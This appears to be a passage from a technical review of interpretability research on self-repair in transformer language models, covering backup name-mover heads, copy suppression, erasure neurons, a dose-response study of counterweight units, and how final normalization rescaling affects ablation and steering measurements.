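To see whether the method works beyond name movers, Gong and colleagues compared its scores with measured repair in twelve test cases, using separate prompts for the two. The cases covered four kinds of primary head: name movers, the heads that steer their attention, heads that detect repeated tokens, and induction heads, which predict that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. Ranking heads by score correlated positively with ranking them by repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Outside the original circuit, the score is therefore only a weak guide to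 which heads do the repair.

They also tried eight models from six other families (Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma 2, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5). They removed each model's main induction heads, used the method to choose further induction heads, and added these to the circuit. A good circuit should respond to the removal as the full model does. The chosen heads improved this match more than the same number of random heads in all eight models, but random heads are a weak comparison because most heads have nothing to do with induction. The chosen heads did better than the model's next strongest induction heads in five of the eight models, which is close to what chance would give.

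### Dropout and damage during training

Nobody removes attention heads from a model in normal use, so McGrath and colleagues remark that protection against their loss looks like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues suggested that this protection came from dropout. Dropout disables random units throughout training, which penalizes a model for relying on any one of them, so the model should learn to spread important computations over several heads.

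McGrath and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla 7B disproves this hypothesis, since it repairs itself even though it was trained without dropout. But dropout could still have increased the number of backups in GPT-2 Small, and testing this would require training the same model with and without it. Dropout also doesn't reliably produce every kind of compensation, since some models trained with it lack the adjacent-layer correction that a later section describes.

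McGrath and colleagues propose another explanation, which they call "natural dropout". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, might occasionally break a component by accident. A model with backups would lose less performance when this happened, so training would favour backups even though they are useless after training. They stress that this is conjecture. Supporting it would require showing that components do break during ordinary training and that models with more backups lose less performance when they do.

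### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Backup heads might be useful if they help a model handle damaged text, since models in use receive damaged text but don't lose heads. Garg and Beck (2026) study this kind of recovery in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They trained two small transformers without MLP layers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers with zeros or wrong values. The 10-layer model had seen only clean sequences in training, but it still predicted the next number correctly half the time with 40% of the numbers replaced.

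To see where recovery happens, researchers ran the model on a damaged sequence and replaced the activations at chosen positions with those from a run on the undamaged sequence. In the first layer, restoring a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By layers 3 to 4, restoring undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. Five larger language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, showed the same shift on question-answering tasks with damaged wording.

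These results don't show that self-repair helps a model during training or afterwards. Garg and Beck describe recovery from damaged inputs and recovery from ablation as "related but distinct" problems, and they don't compare models with different amounts of self-repair. Their number task may not require repair. They never replaced the last number, and in a sequence with a constant step the step can be worked out from any two intact neighbours, so a model could answer from the undamaged numbers alone. They also trained the small models with dropout at a rate of 0.1, so dropout could be a source of the robustness even though the training sequences were clean.

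Ablating 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer, by making them spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens, barely changed accuracy on damaged sequences on average. Recovery may not depend on particular heads, or other layers may have compensated for the ablated ones. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Further training on damaged sequences gave the result closest to a training benefit. After training with half the numbers replaced, the 10-layer model tolerated 90% damage, up from 40%, at the same accuracy, and its accuracy on clean sequences stayed at 99.7%. When 90% of the numbers were replaced in training, accuracy on clean sequences fell to 60%. So models can learn to tolerate damage present in training, as the dropout explanation assumes. But Garg and Beck damaged the inputs deliberately and heavily, whereas natural dropout would require ordinary training to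 damage the model's own components often enough to matter.

### Iterative inference

Backup behaviour may also arise even if it isn't useful to the model. Wang and colleagues point out that training is unlikely to favour exact duplicates, but that heads with different roles across the whole training text may overlap on one narrow task. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition, in which a model packs more features into its activations than they have dimensions, as another possible explanation, but they don't develop the idea.

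Rushing and Nanda propose a fuller account, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer treats the residual stream as a current guess at the output and reduces the remaining error. Under this hypothesis, name moving begins when an early component writes into the stream a signal that a name is needed, to which several later heads can respond. The earliest of these heads copies the name and probably also writes a signal that the name has been copied, so the others stay inactive. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal remains and nothing cancels it, so a later head copies the name without any part of the model having to detect the ablation.

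Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers also move names on ordinary text, so this is part of their normal function. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups moved names on the indirect-object task too. This fits the idea that both groups respond to the same signal and that the name movers normally act first. But feeding a later head the earlier stream is equivalent to zeroing every attention and MLP layer in between, so the experiment removes much more than the name movers' output. It doesn't show that the backups are normally inactive because of a signal that the name has already been moved.

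Rushing and Nanda also tested directly for a signal that a task is already done. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads. For one head in GPT-2 Medium, the direct effect fell, and it fell further as they added more of the output. They call such heads self-repressing and suggest that their output signals to later heads that the task no longer needs doing. In the example they plot, they added three times the head's output, a large disturbance that could lower the head's direct effect in other ways. For instance, it could increase the norm of the stream, so that the normalization before the head shrinks everything else the head reads. This can't fully explain the results, because the same treatment increased the direct effect of other heads. The hypothesis doesn't easily explain these self-reinforcing heads either, since a signal that a task is done should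 not make a head do more of it.

Rushing and Nanda also report what they call anecdotal evidence against their own hypothesis. Induction heads, and heads that pass on information about the previous token, don't seem to be repaired, although under the hypothesis any head able to do the same job should step in. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these tasks may be so basic that a model has dedicated heads for them. Other tasks may be too complex for several heads to share. For example, the heads that steer the name movers' attention belong to a circuit whose steps must happen in order across several layers.

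Conditional Co-Ablation makes the evidence on induction heads less clear. In all eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues found further induction heads that improved the circuit's match to the full model after the main ones were removed. In GPT-2 Small, their score had a weak positive rank correlation with measured repair for induction heads too. This suggests that induction has some backup. However, the rank correlation depends only on the order of the heads, so it could be positive even if the heads together restored very little of what the ablation removed.

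## Suppressing heads and neurons that relax when their target is removed

Some heads and neurons compensate for a missing component by suppressing less, unlike backup heads, which contribute more. In ordinary runs, these suppressing components lower logits that earlier components have raised. When an earlier component is ablated, they lower those logits less. The answer's logit then falls by less than the ablated component's direct effect, even though no other component has taken over its role.

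### Erasure and anti-erasure

Suppose an early head adds 2.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron subtracts 70% of that, as in the earlier anti-erasure example. Zeroing the head then lowers the logit by only 0.6, because the neuron no longer subtracts 1.4. That 1.4 is counted as repair in the self-repair formula. The neuron's subtraction is called erasure, and when the subtraction disappears after the ablation, that is called anti-erasure.

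Rushing and Nanda use the term "erasure" only when the later component responds to the earlier one. If the head and the neuron instead both respond to a third component before them, zeroing the head leaves the neuron subtracting 1.4, and the logit falls by the full 2.0. The two cases look the same in an ordinary run, so finding two components that push a logit in opposite directions doesn't establish erasure. That requires changing the earlier component and checking whether the later one changes too.

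### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

Head 10.7 (also written L10H7) usually helps on ordinary web text, according to *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023). Judged on the indirect-object task alone, heads 10.7 and 11.10 look like a defect because they lower the correct name's logit.

Head 10.7 acts when earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

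To find out how typical this is, the researchers mean-ablated the head and sampled from the 5% of predictions on which it mattered most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sampled cases, a repeated token was in the model's top ten predictions just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was one of the ten whose logits it lowered most.

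The head's weights support the same conclusion. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, if the model were predicting a given token, the earlier token the head would attend to most is that same token.

They then removed everything from the head except this mechanism. At each position, they kept its response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that response they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They compared the resulting predictions with the model's ordinary ones using KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The share of the head's effect that this reduced version preserves is

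1 − (KL divergence with the reduced head) / (KL divergence with the head mean-ablated)

and it came to 76.9%. The remainder may come from other functions of the head or from the crude 5% cutoff.

Copy suppression produces self-repair on the indirect-object task. The name movers make "Mary" a strong prediction, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. When the name movers are ablated, these two heads attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributed to the correct name's lead before and after the ablation, then divided each head's increase by the sum of all the changes. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of that sum.

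The backup heads supplied another part of the recovery through a different mechanism. When a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend to that name less and the suppressing heads attend to it more. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads copy the name more and the suppressing heads suppress it less. Both changes help the model predict the right name.

This account is incomplete because the later heads respond to more than the prediction of "Mary". The researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that raises Mary's logit from what the later heads use to decide where to attend. Most backup heads barely changed, and the suppressing heads also turned out to depend on other information in the name movers' output. It is not known what this information is.

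The two suppressing heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, the residual stream predicts the token less strongly, so head 11.10 has less to suppress. Ablating head 10.7 therefore makes head 11.10 suppress more.

Copy suppression heads are useful in ordinary runs, so they don't raise the question of why a model would keep unused spares. McDougall and colleagues speculate that these heads may correct naive copying by earlier heads or keep the model from being overconfident. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

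By this mechanism, a steering vector that raises the logit of a word already in the text should make a copy-suppressing head attend to that word and lower its logit. If the word hasn't appeared yet, the head has no earlier occurrence to attend to, so this head, at least, shouldn't counteract the vector.

### Erasure neurons in the last MLP layer

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers, each measured as a whole, lowered the answer's logit less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked at individual neurons. They resample-ablated head 11 of layer 10 in Pythia-160M, just before the last MLP layer, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most. They then picked out the neuron that repaired the most on each of these tokens.

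That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the ordinary run and lowered it less after the ablation, as anti-erasure predicts. The last MLP layer as a whole often raised the same logit strongly, so summing over a layer can hide neurons that have the opposite effect.

Choosing the neuron with the largest rise favours neurons that start low, so some of this pattern would appear even if the changes were random. But random changes would often push the neuron well above zero, and most of these neurons only became less negative.

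A few neurons often do a large part of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 8 of layer 30 and looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. On more than 40% of these tokens, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. If the repair were split evenly among the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer, each would make up for far less.

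Different neurons repair the ablation on different texts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no single neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. However, the same neurons often recur within one prompt. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to "suppression neurons", which other researchers had found to lower the probability of particular groups of related tokens. If each neuron opposes its own group, the neurons that relax will depend on which tokens the ablated head was promoting. In that case, a list of a model's erasure neurons made from some texts won't necessarily hold for others.

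The few strong neurons are only part of the last layer's response. Roughly 60% of the layer's neurons hardly changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that partly cancelled. If the strongest neurons restore 1.2 logits and hundreds of others together remove 0.7, the layer repairs 0.5 logits, and the strongest neurons account for 240% of that repair. In Llama-7B, only the strongest repairing neuron lowered the correct token's logit in a typical run without ablation. Some neurons that help after an ablation were therefore not erasing anything beforehand, so sparse anti-erasure explains only part of the last layer's response.

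### Heads that clear the residual stream

Erasure may also free space in the residual stream. A model has many more neurons and head outputs than the residual stream has dimensions, so earlier researchers speculated that some components clear away information that later layers no longer need. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case of this "memory management" in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), which studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

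They tracked how much of each component's output was still in the stream after each later layer. If b is the component's output and a is the stream, the measure is

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing remains along its direction. On 300 samples of training text, the output of head 2 in layer 0 stayed at about 1 through layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2, the median fell to 0.12.

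Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to this output. Together they cancelled a median of 90.7% of it (interquartile range 70% to 113%). A figure above 100% means the heads wrote more than enough to cancel the output.

To test whether these six heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from what the six heads copy forward, without changing where they attend. The measure after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91. They conclude that around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on reading head 0.2's output. The rest may come from a common cause, which Rushing and Nanda do not count as erasure.

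Direct logit attribution, the common method of inferring a component's role from its direct effects, can overstate the contribution of a head whose output is later erased. On the model's top two predictions in 30 texts, the direct effects of head 0.2 and the erasing heads correlated at −0.70. The slope was −0.61, so the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution. Ablating head 0.2 should therefore change the logits by only about 39% of its direct effect.

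Even the remaining 39% may not reflect the head's role. The researchers wrote four prompts whose most likely next tokens happened to line up with head 0.2's output. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Head 0.2's direct effect favours "bottom" over "top". When the researchers gave the head input from unrelated text, its direct effect on the difference between "bottom" and "top" stayed the same across 300 samples, so the head can't have been working out the answer from the cupboard sentence. Other heads with a large direct effect on the four prompts lost much of it under the same replacement, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

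The finding is from one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues present it as an example without saying how common such heads are. They recommend checking direct effects on varied prompts and combining these measurements with interventions. The likely effect on steering is easier to predict than for erasure neurons, because a head whose attention stays fixed copies forward a nearly linear function of what it reads. The same six heads should therefore remove much of any vector that an experimenter adds along head 0.2's output, provided the vector is present at the positions they read.

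### Testing suppression at several doses

All these cases come from comparing an ordinary run with one size of disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues varied the size, using doses of λ = +1, +½, 0, −½, −1, −3, −5 and −7, where +1 is a neuron's ordinary value and −1 is its value on the partner statement. The last three doses go beyond any value that occurs in the pair.

They tested four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on judging whether factual statements are true. They made each false statement by replacing the answer in a true one with another of the same type, and kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. The margin is the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong one.

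They first found a core in each model, made up of one neuron in Llama and two in each of the others. Setting the core to its value on the partner statement removes 53% to 57% of the margin. They then looked for later units that might respond to the core. A unit is a neuron, an output channel of an attention head, or one of the main directions in which a head or MLP layer writes. They picked units using only the weights, keeping those whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", in English or another language. Of these, 81 are late enough in the models for the core to affect them.

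To see what a unit does while the core is disturbed, they placed one intervention inside another:

1. Run a statement with the core at dose λ and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose, measured from that statement's own ordinary value, and record the value the unit takes.
3. Run the first statement again with the core at dose λ, this time setting the unit to the value from step 2.
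4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1.

The result, E, is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. The core is at the same dose in steps 1 and 3, so the subtraction cancels the core's own lost contribution. Later components can respond in both runs, so E is a total effect and can be used even for units far from the output.

For example, the procedure picks up a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma that promotes the word "wrong". In ordinary runs on true statements, E is −1.42, so the neuron opposes the correct verdict. With the core at −1, overriding the neuron lowers the margin from 1.55 to 1.08, so the neuron now supports the verdict by 0.47.

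### The straight-line law

Between λ = +1 and λ = −1, E follows a straight line for most units:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the contribution follows the core. The researchers fitted one γ per unit and separate values of *own* for true and false statements. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, because it passes on the core's signal and its contribution falls when the signal does.

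The strongest counterweight in Qwen, a neuron in layer 27, has own = −1.78 and γ = −1.16 on true statements. The fitted line and the measurements compare as follows.

| Dose λ | Line | Measured E |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (ordinary run) | −2.94 | −2.86 |
| −1 (partner's value) | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| −3 | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| −5 | 4.03 | 3.95 |
| −7 | 6.35 | 4.08 |

In the ordinary run, this neuron lowers the margin by almost three logits. Reversing the core's signal shrinks this effect to half a logit, so the rest of the model appears to recover 2.4 logits even though the neuron still opposes the right answer. This is anti-erasure on a continuous scale. Past −1 the line no longer fits, and the measured value first rises above it and then levels off near 4.

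Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. All 18 reliable units in Llama were counterweights, while Mistral had 11 counterweights and eight relays. Relays make an ablation more damaging, so the same core has some downstream units that soften its loss and others that worsen it.

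Ahmad and colleagues claim, based on these slopes, that ablation merely releases existing opposition, which would mean that the model doesn't detect damage or respond to it. The neuron in Qwen supports this claim, since it opposes the verdict most strongly when the model is intact. Most of the counterweights they found in the three larger-margin models behave the same way.

But a unit with a negative slope can still support the right answer. One direction in an attention head in layer 22 of Mistral has own = 0.30 and γ = −0.08. The fitted line gives it a contribution of +0.22 in the ordinary run and +0.39 with the core reversed. It supports the right verdict throughout, and more strongly as the core weakens, as a backup already active in ordinary runs would. Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight because of its slope. Their law therefore covers both suppressors that relax and partly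 active backups that do more, but the general claim about released opposition describes only the suppressors well.

Part of the evidence for a straight line comes from doses left out of the fit. The researchers fitted each line to the responses at doses +1, 0 and −1 and tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance there, depending on the model, and typically missed by 9% of a unit's range. This shows that the response is smooth, but many smooth curves would do well at the new doses because they lie between the old ones. Joining the measured points on either side gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve through the three fitted points gave about a sixth. The researchers report this and don't claim to have ruled out other smooth curves.

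The smooth response is evidence against a component that switches on at one fixed level of damage. It is weaker evidence against a component that switches on at different levels for different statements, because each measured point is an average over hundreds of pairs, and an average over many sudden steps can look like a gentle slope. Curves for individual pairs would help settle this.

### Evidence from the weights and from GPT-2 Small

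If the coupling between core and counterweight exists before any ablation, it should be visible in the weights. For each unit, the researchers measured how closely the vector the core writes matches the vector the unit reads, compared with 2,000 random vectors of the same kind in that layer. Units with a closer match tended to have larger slopes in all four models, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

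The match doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also predicts a unit's contribution in the ordinary run about as well as it predicts the unit's slope, so it isn't a specific sign of repair. A unit that stayed silent until the core failed would also need to read the core's output. The weights show which units can respond to the core, but interventions are needed to find the shape of their response.

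The response doesn't depend on how the core is disturbed. The researchers trained a separate intervention to flip the verdict by changing many attention and MLP outputs at once. Of 31 units that were inactive or opposed to the verdict in ordinary runs, 15 came to support it for both true and false statements under the core swap, the trained intervention and the two combined. The final normalization accounts for at most 4.5% of the response in the units they checked.

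They also applied the method to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, whose components other researchers had already chosen. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and made pairs by swapping the two names in a sentence. Ten heads from the circuit are in the two layers after these. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. None of the heads that the core couldn't reach had a reliable slope.

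Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest. Copy suppression explains the difference. In an ordinary run, the name movers copy "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers Mary's logit. After the exchange, they copy "John", so the head should lower John's logit instead, which favors "Mary". An ablation stops the head from lowering Mary's logit but doesn't make it lower John's, so the head probably accounts for a smaller share of repair after an ablation than it does here.

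Head 11.10 did not fit the law at first, because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. It reads the core mostly through head 10.7, and controlling head 10.7 as well made head 11.10's response nearly linear. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the two heads compensate for each other. The law can therefore fail for a unit simply because another counterweight lies between it and the core.

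Five of the seven heads that followed the law are documented backup name movers. Their negative slopes confirm that they contribute more as the name movers' signal falls. As in Mistral, this doesn't mean that they work against the right name in ordinary runs, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group support the right name.

### How far the dose study reaches

Apart from the small check on GPT-2, the evidence for counterweights comes only from the true/false task. The researchers also chose units that write legible words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 describes only that sample. The work is a preprint from October 2026, and other groups have had little time to repeat it.

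The size of the response varies a lot between models. With the core at −1, the neuron in layer 38 of Gemma restores 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. Overriding the featured counterweight in Llama removes only 1.7% of the remaining margin. In Qwen, instruction training reduced the response. Four strong counterweights restored 22% to 27% of what the intervention had removed in the base model, compared with 9% to 10% in the instruction-trained version. The same units respond in both versions, so instruction training didn't create them.

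Doses beyond −1 resemble strong steering because they push the core past any value it takes on the pair. In Gemma and Qwen, each further increase in dose had less effect on the verdict. On true statements, four successive increases lowered Gemma's margin by 2.85, 2.38, 1.09 and 0.54 logits. In Llama, where the counterweights are weakest, each increase lowered the margin by 2.1 to 2.7 logits. Ahmad and colleagues link the diminishing effect to the counterweights' growing contribution, but the counterweights level off at high doses, so they may not be the only cause.

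## The final normalization as a source of repair

The final normalization can also compensate for an ablation, even if no head or neuron responds. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number that depends on the stream's length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. This restores part of the lost logit.

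### How the scale enters a logit

GPT-2 and Pythia use a normalization called LayerNorm. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) write it in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, it is

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the average of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction of the average. Researchers can fold the subtraction, γ and β into the neighbouring matrices, because those steps are linear. That leaves the division by a scale S, which is proportional to the length of the stream.

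Rushing and Nanda derive the effect of an ablation when only this scale changes in response. They consider a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia, where the attention and MLP layers with the same number read the same stream, so no other component reads the head's output. Let r be the final stream, L the fixed vector used to compute one token's logit, and ΔH the change in the head's output.

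1. In the ordinary run, the logit is (r · L)/S.
2. After the ablation, the stream is r + ΔH and the scale is S′, so the new logit is (r · L)/S′ + (ΔH · L)/S′.
3. The first term equals (S/S′)·logit. The second equals (S/S′)·ΔDE, where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale S.
4. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 1, ablation reduces that effect to zero, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−1) = −1.02, so the logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1. The self-repair formula therefore gives 0.18, even though no other component has changed its output.

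A change of 2% matters because it acts on the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's direct effect. If the direct effect had been 0.1, the logit would have changed by 0.2 − 0.102, a rise of about 0.1. In general, the repair from normalization exceeds the loss, and the logit rises, whenever the head's direct effect is smaller than the logit times the fraction by which the scale shrank.

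Rescaling doesn't restore what the head contributed, however. It multiplies all the centred logits by the same factor, so it can't change the order of the tokens and adds little to the gap between two close candidates. If the right token has a logit of 10 and another token has 9, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the right token's logit but only 0.02 to its lead. Studies that measure the difference between two names' logits should therefore find less repair from this source than studies that measure a single logit.

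### How much ablations shrink the stream

Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation shortens the stream because components often write in similar directions. If c is the head's output, removing it gives a stream whose squared length is

‖r − c‖² = ‖r‖² − 2(r · c) + ‖c‖²

If a stream has length 100 and an output has length 10, with a cosine of 0.25 between them, removing the output reduces the stream's squared length from 10,000 to 10,000 − 500 + 100 = 9,600. The new length is about 98, and S/S′ is about 1.02. Adding a replacement output of length 10 at right angles to the remaining stream raises the squared length to 9,700 and lowers the ratio to about 1.015. Resample ablation should therefore cause somewhat less rescaling than zero ablation.

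Rushing and Nanda compared the final normalization scale before and after ablating head 2 in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of a million tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The scale shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. On the selected tokens the head strongly favours the right answer, and other components probably do too, so its output is likely to align with the residual stream more than usual. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about typical heads on typical text.

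They also plotted another head in the same layer, where only the rescaling can cause repair. Zero-ablating this head sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Zero-ablating a head in this layer can shorten the stream by around 5%, enough to offset a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 10. The type of ablation doesn't always matter this much. For one last-layer head of GPT-2 Small, all three types changed the scale by similar amounts, while for another, zero ablation changed it far more than the other two did.

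To estimate how much the normalization contributes to repair, Rushing and Nanda took the total repair, subtracted the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, and assigned the remainder to the normalization. On each head's top 2% of tokens, the normalization restored around 30% of the head's direct effect, averaged across many layers and several models. They also describe this figure as a share of the self-repair, but the two shares can differ a lot. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and later changes restore 0.6, of which the normalization supplies 0.3, then the normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

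They warn against treating the 30% as precise, because it is an average of values capped at 0 and 100%. They point out that the result could partly mean that the rescaling restores more than the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases. Values of 100% on 30% of tokens and 0 on the rest would give the same average as 30% on every token.

Baroni and colleagues studied the same issue without cutting off extreme values. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the usual direct effect, which keeps the scale frozen, with the change in the logit after subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the scale. Across 1,000 sequences, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they fine-tuned the model to divide by a constant, the gap disappeared, as the formula implies. The 49% counts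 gaps in both directions, so it isn't a rate of repair. Still, it means the direct effects in the self-repair formula often poorly estimate what removing a head does, even before any later component responds.

Normalization also precedes every attention and MLP layer, so a shorter stream changes the input to later components. Gong and colleagues tested whether this accounts for the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small by repeating their ablations with the divisors fixed at their values from the ordinary run. The backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, while the average growth among the other heads fell below zero. Fixing the divisors also improved their method's separation of backups from other heads, raising its score from 0.94 to 0.98. Rescaling had therefore made many unrelated heads look more important after the knockout, but it explains only a small part of the backups'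 growth.

### The 4.5% bound from the dose study

Ahmad and colleagues found a much lower figure when they perturbed a few core neurons by measured amounts on a true/false task. They asked whether their counterweights appeared to respond only because the normalization scale had changed. If only the scale changed, each unit's contribution E would be multiplied by the gain g, the ordinary scale divided by the perturbed one, so rescaling could explain only a change of (g − 1)·E.

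Ahmad and colleagues measured the gain g on 50 pairs of statements in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found values between 0.89 and 1.16. The case where rescaling explained the largest share of the change was the strongest counterweight in Qwen, on true statements at a dose of −7. Its ordinary contribution was −2.86 and the gain was 0.89, so rescaling alone would raise the contribution by 0.11 × 2.86, or about 0.31, which is 4.5% of the observed rise of 6.94. At a dose of −1, rescaling explained at most 0.6%. In half of the cases they tabulated, it would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change. A positive multiplier also cannot explain why the featured units in all three models switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

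These results are compatible with the 30% because the interventions differ. Rushing and Nanda took a head's output away, which tends to shorten the stream. Ahmad and colleagues moved the core neurons toward and then beyond their values on the opposite statement, which at high doses injects more than it removes. If the shift has size a along a unit vector w, the squared length of the stream h becomes

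‖h + aw‖² = ‖h‖² + 2a(h · w) + a²

The middle term is negative because the shift goes against the stream's prevailing direction, but the last term grows with the square of the dose and outweighs it at high enough doses. On true statements, the stream in Gemma and Qwen was longer than usual at high doses. In Llama, which has a single core neuron, it kept getting shorter, and the gain reached 1.16 at a dose of −7. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization matters when researchers delete components, and they keep a frozen-scale control for such experiments.

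The two figures also measure different things. The 30% is the share of a head's lost effect on a logit that is restored by rescaling the entire logit. The 4.5% is the share of the change in one later unit's contribution that is due to rescaling. In Llama, a gain of 1.16 magnifies every direct contribution to the final margin by 16%, but it explains none of the featured unit's response because it pushes that unit's contribution the wrong way. So the small bound supports the claim that counterweights really respond, but it doesn't imply that rescaling has a small effect on the output.

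### What happens when steering lengthens the stream

Adding a vector usually has the opposite effect to removing a component. Suppose a steering vector half as long as the residual stream, and at right angles to it, is added just before the final normalization. The residual stream becomes √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12 times as long, so the normalization divides by a scale 12% larger and every existing direct contribution shrinks to about 0.89 of its size. A token's logit of 10 falls to about 8.9 if the vector has no direct effect on it.

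A vector of this length isn't unusual. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length and tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table shows how the normalization changes a perpendicular vector at several strengths, with the length of the original stream set to 1.

| Vector's length | New length of the stream | Existing contributions shrink to | Vector's length after normalization |
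|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The normalization never reverses the vector, but it makes further increases in strength less effective. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 raises the vector's normalized length by only a quarter, while the rest of the stream loses more than a third of its remaining weight. Some of the levelling-off at high steering strengths may come from this rescaling and not from components that oppose the vector. A vector that points partly along the stream lengthens it more than a perpendicular one does, and a vector that points partly against the stream can shorten it, which magnifies everything else after normalization.

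These numbers apply to the normalization right after the injection. A vector added in the middle of the model first affects the next layer's input, where everything else is scaled to 0.89 of its usual size. Its effect on the final normalization scale depends on its length relative to the final stream. If the stream has grown fourfold by then and the vector hasn't changed, the vector is an eighth as long as the stream and lengthens it by less than 1%.

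Models also use the final normalization in ordinary runs. Some neurons in the last MLP layer, known as entropy or confidence neurons, have large output weights but write mostly in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that raising one such neuron's activation sharply increased the normalization scale, which made the predictions less confident but hardly changed the order of the tokens. In some cases, though, raising it made the predictions more confident. Another neuron had the reverse effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found such neurons in LLaMA2 7B as well.

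Baroni and colleagues confirmed that these neurons depend on the normalization. Ablating the three strongest ones in GPT-2 Medium made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the version that divides by a constant. A steering vector with almost no direct effect on any token could also change a model's confidence through the normalization.

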